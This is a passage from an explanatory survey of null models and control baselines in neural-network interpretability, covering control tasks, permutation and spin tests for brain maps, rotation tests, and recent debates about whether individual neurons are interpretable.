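The subscripts are derivatives. The advection term, u·uₓ, describes the flow carrying itself along, and the diffusion term, ν·uₓₓ, describes viscosity smoothing it out. The claim is that the trained network represents each of these terms separately in its last hidden layer. Patil and colleagues used as their statistic the R² of a linear probe trained to predict the term at each point. They took the correct values from independent solutions rather than from the network's output. That output is a linear function of the last layer, so values derived from it could have correlated with the layer even if the network had learned no physics.

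For each problem, the null set contained five untrained networks and the networks trained on other problems. Every null network went through the same analysis, and the networks trained on the problem itself had to score above the 95th percentile of the null scores. Patil and colleagues rejected shuffling a term's values across the grid, because any smooth quantity easily passes that test.

On the six problems used to develop the method, probes beat the null for 16 of 25 physical quantities, and the best single SAE feature did so for 13. For Burgers' equation, the probe recovered advection with an R² of 0.45 and diffusion with 0.66, while both null thresholds were about 0.07. For the heat equation, the null networks did as well as the trained one, because the solution is so smooth that probes on every network reached an R² of nearly 1. The trained network's score would have looked like a perfect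 result if it had been compared with a baseline of zero.

Patil and colleagues then wrote five predictions and their scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped fingerprint of the code before training any network on the held-out problems. To pass, a probe had to exceed the null threshold by at least 0.05. The table shows the results for the three held-out problems that tested the equations' terms.

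| Held-out problem | Term | Trained R² | Null 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, new starting shape | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 |
| | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 |
| | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 |

All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 checks passed. The failed check concerned how much the advection term improves between the third and fifth layers in the advection–diffusion networks, where the third layer already represented most of the term. One of the five predictions was a negative control, which predicted that the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not beat the null by the margin. SAE features also aligned with every term beyond the null.

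The gaps are often smaller for advection because much of the information about the advection terms can be recovered from x, t and the network's output. A cubic polynomial in those three variables predicted the advection terms with an R² between 0.81 and 0.96. For diffusion, the polynomial reached only 0.36 to 0.70, while the probe on the hidden layer reached about 0.99. The diffusion results are therefore the stronger evidence, though the comparison is rough because the polynomial fit used 20 inputs and the probe used 128.

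Networks that had failed to solve their problems provided another check. On a version of Burgers' equation with a sharper shock, the probe recovered the size of the solution's slope with an R² of 0.54, below the null threshold of 0.82, so the method does not find this structure in every trained network.

Evidence that the networks use these features is more mixed. When Patil and colleagues removed the feature that best matched a physical quantity, 48 to 49 per cent of the change in the solution fell in the fifth of the domain where that quantity was largest, compared with 21 to 26 per cent for control features with an equally large overall effect. But removing a matched feature did not consistently make the network violate its equation more than removing a control did. For one held-out equation, the effect was the opposite of the prediction. This prediction was separate from the five predictions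 about terms.

For the held-out problems, the null set included all 18 development networks, three of which had learned Burgers' equation itself from a different starting shape. Those three count as null networks for the first two rows of the table, yet the null threshold for diffusion was only 0.149. This limits the main claim, because it means the probe finds the diffusion term of one particular solution rather than a general ability to compute diffusion for that equation.

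All the null networks also represent different solutions from the network under test. A stricter null would be the same architecture trained on examples of the correct solution, without the equation. If its last layer represented diffusion equally well, the structure would come from fitting that solution rather than from learning the equation.

### What a strict null costs

Any of these nulls may keep part of the mechanism being tested (the smuggling argument), which can greatly reduce the test's power. In an invented example, networks without the mechanism score 60 on average, networks with it score 80, and scores vary between networks with a standard deviation of 5. If the null removes the whole mechanism, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects it 99 per cent of the time. If the null keeps 70 per cent of the mechanism's effect, its average rises to 74 and the power falls to about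 33 per cent. Drawing more null networks hardly helps, because their average stays at 74.

How much of the mechanism these nulls preserve depends on the claim. Keeping the trained embeddings does not reduce the test's power if the claim is about the blocks, but it hides much of the effect if the claim is that training produced a map. Networks trained on another task are a poor null for any mechanism that both tasks require. For example, almost any image classifier would contain an edge detector, so failing to beat such networks would not show that the network being tested lacks one.

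*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data and describes the choice of null as one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest audit requires each result to beat every kind of null at once, by comparing it with the highest of their 95th percentiles. A result that passes is hard to dismiss, but a failure is hard to interpret because the null that the result failed to beat may have kept the mechanism. Reporting the score against each null separately shows which structure accounts for the result.

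A strict null can also be uninformative when the structure it keeps could never have produced the result. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, examined this problem in language models that predict a small network's outputs from its weights. Such a model might calculate the outputs, or it might guess them from statistics of the weights. Their control permutes the columns of the last weight matrix, as in the three-by-three example, which keeps the entries and singular values but connects hidden units to the wrong outputs. A model that relies on those statistics should repeat its old answer, while one that calculates should give the permuted network's outputs.

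The control separates the two only if the preserved statistics are enough to predict the original answers and the rewiring changes those answers in a specific way. None of the ordinary sets of networks that Kumar and Najan tried met both conditions for the same quantity. In 60 image classifiers, weight statistics helped predict overall accuracy, but swapping two random columns affected accuracy almost exactly as their chosen swap did (a correlation of 0.975). The chosen swap had a specific effect on individual images, but the preserved statistics predicted the classifier's answer for an image 22 per cent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing its most common answer.

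One test used 24 small networks in which a shortcut based on preserved structure was right 94.8 per cent of the time, so accuracy on the original networks could barely distinguish the shortcut from exact calculation. On the inputs where rewiring changed the answer, the shortcut gave the new answer only 5.7 per cent of the time, while exact calculation always gave it. The language model Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer 90.6 per cent of the time and the old one 1 per cent.

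## Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can also randomize the labels and leave the trained network unchanged. "Shuffled labels" can mean any of three procedures, which test different claims.

| Procedure | What it randomizes | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | The labels of the probe's examples | The network, its activations and the number of examples with each label | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
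| Control task | One label for each word, used wherever the word occurs | The network, its activations and a fixed link between word and label | How well could the probe do by memorizing words? |
| Retrained network | The labels that the network itself learns from | The architecture, the inputs and the training method | Does the finding depend on a real relationship between inputs and labels? |

Permuted labels and control tasks are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which fits both. If a researcher permutes the labels of individual tokens for a part-of-speech probe, "walk" may be an adverb in one sentence and a pronoun in the next, and on new text the probe can do little better than guess the most common label. In a control task, "walk" has the same random label everywhere, so a probe can learn it. The part-of-speech probes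 in the original study of control tasks scored between 64 and 94 per cent on such labels. Permuted labels are therefore a much easier baseline to beat than a control task.

### A permutation test on six sentences

Suppose an SAE feature has activations of 7, 8 and 9 on three positive sentences from film reviews, and 2, 3 and 5 on three negative ones. The difference in means is 8 − 3.33, or 4.67. There are 20 ways to choose which three sentences count as positive. Only the real labelling gives a difference this large, so p = 1/20, or 0.05. (The 20 already include the real labelling, so there is no need to add 1.) If the 7 and the 5 changed places, one other labelling would give a larger difference, and p would be 2/20.

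This calculation assumes that all 20 labellings are equally likely if the feature is unrelated to sentiment. This assumption, called exchangeability, is reasonable if the sentences come from six unrelated reviews. But if three sentences come from each of two reviews, and every sentence takes its review's label, only two labellings are possible. The real one gives the larger difference, so p = 1/2. The feature might be responding to the title of one of the films rather than to sentiment.

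More sentences per review make the error worse. Suppose there are 100 reviews of ten sentences each and, in the extreme case, all ten sentences of a review have the same activation. The data then have 1,000 rows but only 100 independent cases, and shuffling the rows makes the null distribution too narrow by a factor of √10. A difference counts as significant at the 5 per cent level once it exceeds 1.96/√10 ≈ 0.62 of its true standard deviation, which happens by chance 54 per cent of the time.

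The remedy is to shuffle labels between whole reviews. Three positive and three negative reviews again give 20 labellings, no matter how many sentences each review contains. Likewise, for prompts made from a few templates, the template is the unit to shuffle.

### Smooth data and brain maps

In smooth data, each value resembles its neighbours, and the resemblance fades with distance. This property is called spatial autocorrelation, and it leaves no clear groups to shuffle. Shuffling individual values destroys the autocorrelation, so almost any smooth quantity looks significant, as every concept did in the physics networks of Patil and colleagues.

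Neuroscientists have the same problem when they correlate two brain maps, such as cortical thickness and a gene's activity across the cortex. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a benchmark for a brain-mapping toolbox, estimates that a map with realistic smoothness has about ten degrees of freedom, whether it has 70 regions or 400. Shuffling the regions of such maps gave false positives in 60 to 70 per cent of tests at the 5 per cent level.

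A rough calculation gives the same figure. With 200 independent regions, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√200, so a correlation beyond ±0.14 is significant. If the maps behave like ten independent regions, the standard deviation is 1/√10, or 0.32, and 66 per cent of chance correlations fall beyond ±0.14.

A better null model generates random maps that are as smooth as the real one. Three methods do this in different ways.

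The spin test projects the map onto a sphere, rotates the sphere by a random angle and projects the result back onto the cortex.

BrainSMASH, which Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, introduced, shuffles the map and then restores its smoothness. It measures smoothness with a variogram, which is half the average squared difference between values a given distance apart. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 along a line, the variogram at distance 1 is 0.5. Shuffled to 3, 1, 4, 2, it is 2.83. BrainSMASH replaces each shuffled value with a weighted average of its k nearest neighbours, giving a smoothed map x′. It then fits a straight line, with slope β and intercept α, from the variogram of x′ to that of the real map, and builds the random map

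x̂ = √|β| x′ + √|α| z

where z is random noise. It tries several values of k and keeps the one with the best fit.

*Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces eigenstrapping. The method splits a brain map into wave patterns on the cortex, from broad to fine, and randomly rotates patterns of similar wavelength among themselves. Adding the rotated patterns together with their original strengths gives a new map with about the same mixture of broad and fine variation, but in different places.

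Koussis and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,000 pairs of unrelated simulated maps at each level of smoothness. The table shows false positive rates at the 5 per cent level. According to NiSpace, most real brain maps have a smoothness between 1 and 2 on this scale.

| Null model | Smoothness 2 | Smoothness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenstrapping | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2% | 36.3% |

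The ranking probably makes eigenstrapping look better than it is, because its developers ran the benchmark and matched the number of wave patterns to the smoothness of the simulated maps. They chose BrainSMASH's settings by looking at the fit. Still, they give a plausible reason for BrainSMASH's errors: its random maps lose smoothness over long distances.

Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, traced the spin test's errors to the projection of the cortex onto a sphere. When they simulated maps directly on a sphere, the false positive rate was 5 per cent at every level of smoothness. When they simulated maps on a folded cortex, the rate rose with smoothness, because projecting the folds onto a sphere changes the distances between points. Discarding the 77.5 per cent of rotations that distorted distances most brought the rate back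 to 5 per cent. Discarding more lowered it further, possibly because the remaining rotations left the map too close to the original. The smuggling argument would then apply, because a null map that resembles the real one preserves the relationship under test.

Even a well-calibrated null can miss real correlations. Eigenstrapping detected nearly all of them in rough maps but missed many of the weaker ones in very smooth maps, where chance correlations are often just as large. On real data, the choice of null changed the p-value for a correlation between gene activity and a map of cognitive functions from 0.008 with BrainSMASH to 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping.

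With maps from many people, a researcher can avoid modelling smoothness by shuffling people instead of places. The SPICE test compares the average correlation between two maps of the same person with the average between maps of randomly paired people, so every map stays intact. This tests something different from shuffling places, because two maps can have similar group averages even if a person's deviation from one average doesn't predict their deviation from the other. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, point out that these tests define correspondence differently, and that a rejection does not show which source of variation caused it.

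Activations along a text can be smooth too. If a probe predicts the topic of each token in a long document, both topic and activations may change slowly. A researcher could shift the whole sequence of labels by a random number of tokens, moving labels that run off the end to the beginning. This keeps the long runs of each topic but breaks their alignment with the activations. Koussis and colleagues compare the spin test to this kind of shift. The shift also needs an exchangeability assumption, which fails if documents have a standard order, such as an introduction followed by methods and results.

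### Control tasks and selectivity

The occurrences of a frequent word also form a group. A probe can learn the word's usual part of speech during training and predict it on new text, even if the network represents only the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a baseline for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, an early language model with two layers that combine words with their context, and English sentences that linguists had annotated using a set of 45 part-of-speech tags.

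To build the control task, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word, using the real frequencies of the tags, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. They then trained the same type of probe on the same activations. A probe can predict the random tag of a word only if the word occurred in its training data, apart from lucky guesses. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

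They also built a control for a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
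| | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | Same, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised real accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points. The small gain in real accuracy may therefore come from the larger probe's greater capacity to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer sentences reduced memorization with little loss of real accuracy, but dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes, did not help consistently. For dependencies, the hidden layer raised real accuracy by 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that simpler probes may miss some information about sentence structure.

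Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scores higher on the real task because word identity is easier to read there, not because it represents parts of speech better.

The same linear probe scored 96.3, with a selectivity of 20.6, on a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but untrained layers above them. Positive selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to use context. A control task breaks the link between a word's tag and everything else about the word, including its spelling. Real tags are easier to predict partly because words ending in "-ing" or "-ly" tend to share a tag, and trained word vectors can reflect that without any context. High selectivity shows only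 that the real labels are easier to extract than arbitrary ones, so Barez and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it shows the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Objections and replies

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe can be too powerful. If T is the tag and R the activation, they define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information

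I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss can never be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best one. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

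They also objected to the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favors ones that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about tags as the sentence itself does. This is because BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English, not of BERT. Good representations differ from others in how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define this ease more precisely.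 The argument weakens their case for using the most powerful probe, since restricted probes are meant to measure ease of extraction.

They proposed control functions as an alternative, which leave the labels unchanged and replace each activation with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the uncertainty about the label that remains with the word vector minus what remains with BERT's activation. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with fastText word vectors, which ignore context, and 0.23 bits with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory the gain cannot be negative, so the negative results in the other languages reflect the probes' failure to extract all the information. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, but was at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

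Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that a probe's loss equals H(T) − I(T; R), where T is the labels and R is the activations, plus a term for how badly the probe fits. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a well-fitted probe, which is the distinction Hewitt and Liang drew. They also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, and reported that the two "highly agree" in a comparison of over 10,000 probe settings.

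The evidence for equivalence is weak. The rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call these strong because they are similar to the correlations between accuracy and loss, but those were just as low. Their derivation also wrongly assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, when the label depends on the word and the activations reveal it.

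*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by selectivity, the gap between these two scores, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can still contain the information needed to predict random labels, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

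*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the control task but replaces accuracy with the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both already have the activations. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on them. Alice uses the probe to compress the next portion, then both retrain it on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. A probe that learns a simple rule saves bits from early on, while one that memorizes a list of words saves bits only on words that have already occurred. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results and is the source of the figures below.

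| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

In the first layer, accuracy on the real and control tags differs by less than six points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits. With word vectors alone, the real tags still take fewer bits than the control tags, even though selectivity is negative. It is negative because a word's vector is the same in every context, which makes it well suited to memorizing words but useless for telling the noun "love" from the verb. The real tags take fewer bits from the first layer than from the second, so the second layer's selectivity is higher because its control task is harder, not because parts of speech are easier to extract from it.

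### How current studies use control tasks

Some researchers still use the original design. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives every word a random part of speech and reports selectivity for a data set of African languages. This design suits questions where memorizing words is the main shortcut, but other properties need a control that matches a different shortcut.

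*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on activations from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, to predict whether patching with a given activation will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task by giving the same random label to all activations at a position, rather than to all occurrences of a word. A probe can predict these labels only from the position.

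Another control shuffles the real labels, but only among activations at the same position. Every position keeps its success rate, so the control probe can still use position to predict success, and the real probe must use other information to beat it. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 on a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 0.263 on a Qwen model with seven billion. In an ordinary permutation test, the margin would also have included whatever the probes gained from position.

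### Networks trained on random labels

Control tasks do not show what a network would look like if it had been trained on meaningless labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on random labels, and the networks learned to fit them. Hewitt and Liang contrast this with their control tasks because Zhang and colleagues drew a separate label for each example, which left no structure to learn. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images.

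A network trained on shuffled labels is still very different from an untrained one. Training has changed the sizes and arrangement of its weights, and it can distinguish thousands of training images well enough to give each its assigned label. It lacks only a rule for labeling that carries over to new images. Maennel and colleagues (2020) found in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that the weights also adapt to the images, by aligning with the directions along which the images vary most. Networks trained this way could then learn a new task faster than networks starting from scratch.

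If a normally trained network differs from an untrained one but not from one trained on random labels, the finding did not require learning the real relationship between inputs and labels. For example, memorizing random labels was enough to produce the modularity that Filan and colleagues measured. Adebayo and colleagues used the same comparison for saliency maps. A match with the network trained on random labels does not show that the feature is absent or useless, because memorizing images may require it too.

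Researchers need to check that the null network fit its labels, since some of Filan and colleagues' networks did not. Memorizing can also take longer than learning a rule, so researchers may be unable to match the two networks on both training time and training accuracy. Starting from a pretrained model can also reduce the test's power. For example, a language model trained further on film reviews with shuffled labels may keep the representation of sentiment it already had.

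Label shuffling does not transfer directly to training a language model from scratch. The labels are the next tokens of the text, which are also later inputs, so shuffling them changes both. A researcher could keep the text as input and use random tokens as targets, but the resulting network would lack grammar, facts and everything else that depends on predicting real text. For a claim about one mechanism, this control removes almost as much as random weights do.

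## Permuted, rotated and resampled activations

A researcher can also keep the trained network and the labels fixed and randomize the activations. This needs no retraining and gives finer control over what the null model preserves. The randomization starts from an activation matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, where a unit is a neuron or one coordinate of a layer's vector.

| Null model | Procedure | What it keeps | What it destroys |
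|---|---|---|---|
| Column shuffle | Reorder each column separately | Each unit's set of values | Correlations between units, and the link to the inputs |
| Row shuffle | Reorder whole rows | Each unit's values and all correlations between units | The link to the inputs |
| Rotation | Multiply every row x by the same random orthogonal matrix Q | All distances and angles, and the link to the inputs | The axes, since each new coordinate mixes all the units |
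| Gaussian draw | Replace every row with μ + Lz | The mean and the covariance | Everything else, including sparsity and clusters |

In the Gaussian draw, μ is the mean activation, z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and L is any matrix for which LLᵀ equals the covariance matrix.

### Four sentences and two neurons

Suppose two neurons respond to four sentences from film reviews, and the first neuron is active only on the positive ones. The table shows their activations under the first three nulls. The rotation turns activations (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b).

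| | Original | Columns shuffled | Rows shuffled | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1, positive | 10, 0 | 5, 10 | 5, 10 | 6, −8 |
| Sentence 2, positive | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 11, 2 |
| Sentence 3, negative | 0, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 0 | 8, 6 |
| Sentence 4, negative | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Correlation between the columns | −0.30 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Distance between sentences 1 and 3 | 14.1 | 5 | 11.2 | 14.1 |

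Both shuffles break the link between the first neuron and sentiment. The rotation preserves the distances between sentences, but afterward no threshold on either coordinate separates the positive sentences from the negative ones. A Gaussian draw with the same mean and covariance would put the first neuron below zero about a fifth of the time, although it was never below zero on the real sentences.

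### Null models with no power

The sentiment is still there after the rotation, and a probe can read it by combining the coordinates. A ridge probe, a common kind of linear probe, chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X is the activation matrix, y holds the labels and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Rotation replaces X with XQᵀ. For every w, the probe can now use Qw instead, which has the same length and gives the same predictions, because XQᵀQw = Xw. The best probe therefore makes exactly the same predictions before and after. In the example, the weights (1, 0) become (0.6, −0.8), and both give 10, 5, 0 and 0.

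Every rotated score equals the real one, so p is 1. This is not evidence against the claim that the layer represents sentiment linearly, because rotation can test only claims about the axes, such as the claim that one neuron detects praise. Small changes to the probe can hide this limit by making the score depend on the axes. A lasso penalty, which sums the absolute weights, rises from 1 to 1.4 in the example, so a lasso probe may score worse after rotation even though rotation removes no information. Rescaling each unit to the same variance before fitting a ridge probe can also change its score.

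The other nulls also cannot test claims about the properties they preserve. A row shuffle gives an SAE the same training vectors in a different order, so it cannot test whether activations are sums of a few directions. A column shuffle preserves how often each neuron is active. A Gaussian draw reproduces the share of variance in each principal component, apart from sampling error.

### The rotation test in Network Dissection

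Neurons were the first units that researchers tried to interpret. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that individual neurons in vision models were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this with a measure that needs no human judge. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels for many concepts, such as lamps or wheels. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then divided the overlap between those regions and a concept's pixels by their union. A unit counted as a detector for the concept with the highest ratio if that ratio exceeded 0.04. The test statistic was the number of different concepts with a detector.

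A random rotation of the activations of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognize places, left the layer with 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer was just as useful for classification, because a later layer could undo the rotation exactly. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version, repeated the full rotation on networks trained on two other image collections, and interpretability again fell significantly.

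This is good evidence that training had aligned concepts with units in those networks. However, a rotation changes the distribution of each coordinate as well as its direction. If each of 256 units is usually near zero and occasionally large, a random mixture of them has a distribution closer to a bell curve, and its top 0.5 per cent stands out less, which may explain some of the loss. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* deals with a similar problem in comparing learned features with neurons and random directions. The learned features had a threshold that removed weak activations, which might have made them easier to describe. They still did better without the threshold, so it did not explain the whole advantage.

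Rotation tests also need a layer whose axes could matter. Inside an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the inputs to that function does not simply rotate its outputs. Researchers therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis. The network applies no such function to the individual coordinates of the vector that the MLP then adds to the residual stream.

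*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits built from MLP neurons with circuits built from coordinates of the MLP's output in Llama 3.1 8B. On the task of choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The parents", the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking components, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and neuron circuits were as small as circuits of SAE features. The comparison resembles a rotation test but is not one, because the step from neurons to output also reduces the number of coordinates.

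### The 2026 case for single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most researchers gave up on neurons too early. They had given up because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

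Cammarata compares these numbers with two from 2023. In a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric. An OpenAI project rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons in another model as interpretable. Cammarata also retrained an old image classifier, InceptionV1, with newer architectural improvements, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before.

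The InceptionV1 comparison held model size and training data fixed, so it supports a conclusion about architecture. The comparison with 2023 changed the models, tools and criteria together. If modern tools can find a plausible main job for almost any direction, a rotated copy of Qwen3-32B's neurons would score well too. This is a real possibility, because Heap and colleagues' automated descriptions scored well on networks with random weights. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on what counts as "one thing", and the same criteria would apply to a rotated control. Chris Potts of Stanford, quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), regards the essay as little more than a hunch.

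Another piece of Cammarata's evidence comes closer to testing the axes. SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). With 10,000 neurons, a random direction's best match among the axes has a cosine of about 0.04, so close copies can't be a coincidence. But the copies could arise because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, whether or not training gave it a coherent meaning. Training SAEs on a network with random weights would show how much of the match comes from the architecture.

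The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons compute. These are the right kind of control for a claim about axes, but the headline figures use other reference points. Descriptions of neurons predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, with random text as the comparison. This tests the description, but a good description of a rotated direction could also pass.

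They also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's specialized "expert" blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A rotation control would rotate the activations, set the smallest 92.2 per cent of coordinates to zero and rotate back. If the rotated coordinates are roughly Gaussian, the largest 7.8 per cent would hold about 38 per cent of the squared length. The evidence for sparse neurons is how much less the same cut raises the loss without the rotation.

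inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions a different part of this result. In models with experts, a component called a router sends each token to a few of them, so an expert's neurons may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. As a control, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. This control has not been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai also applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

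*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines what a neuron adds to the network's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in text about the Gospel writer and also in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, so inputs that look unrelated lead to the same contribution. Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

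That figure is an absolute rate, so by itself it is weak evidence about the axes. A random direction might also rarely contribute two recognizable concepts, simply because it rarely contributes any. A rotation test would also need to measure how often a direction contributes exactly one recognizable concept. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, which tests whether the readings match what the neurons do.

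For practical purposes, the relevant comparison is with other tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches, but were usually beaten by trained classifiers, which need labelled examples. This comparison measures only whether the neurons are useful, so they can do well even if their axes are not special.

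### Matching the simpler statistics

A random direction can be a weak control because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of many neurons. Firing rates change smoothly, neurons are correlated, and similar movements produce similar activity. Together, these properties can create patterns that look like a coordinated computation.

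Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed null models that preserve these simpler features. They arranged recordings by neuron, time and experimental condition, then generated random data with the same means and covariances along all three dimensions. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues had reported in 2012 a rotating pattern in monkeys' motor cortex during reaching. This pattern was stronger in the recordings than in the random data, so the simpler features did not explain it. An ordinary shuffle would have removed the smoothness along with the rotating pattern, as it removes smoothness from brain maps.

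A better random control changed the conclusion about SAE reconstruction errors in GPT-2. Earlier work had found that these errors disturbed the model's output far more than random changes of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that some of the earlier random directions were flawed because they involved subtracting the original activation. With random directions that account for the activations' covariance, the SAE errors no longer seemed abnormally harmful.

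### Shapes made from random words

High dimensionality alone can also produce apparent structure. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported two patterns in the vectors that models use to predict words. Categories such as mammal, bird and fish formed the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. The direction for a broad concept such as animal was perpendicular to the difference between it and a narrower concept such as mammal.

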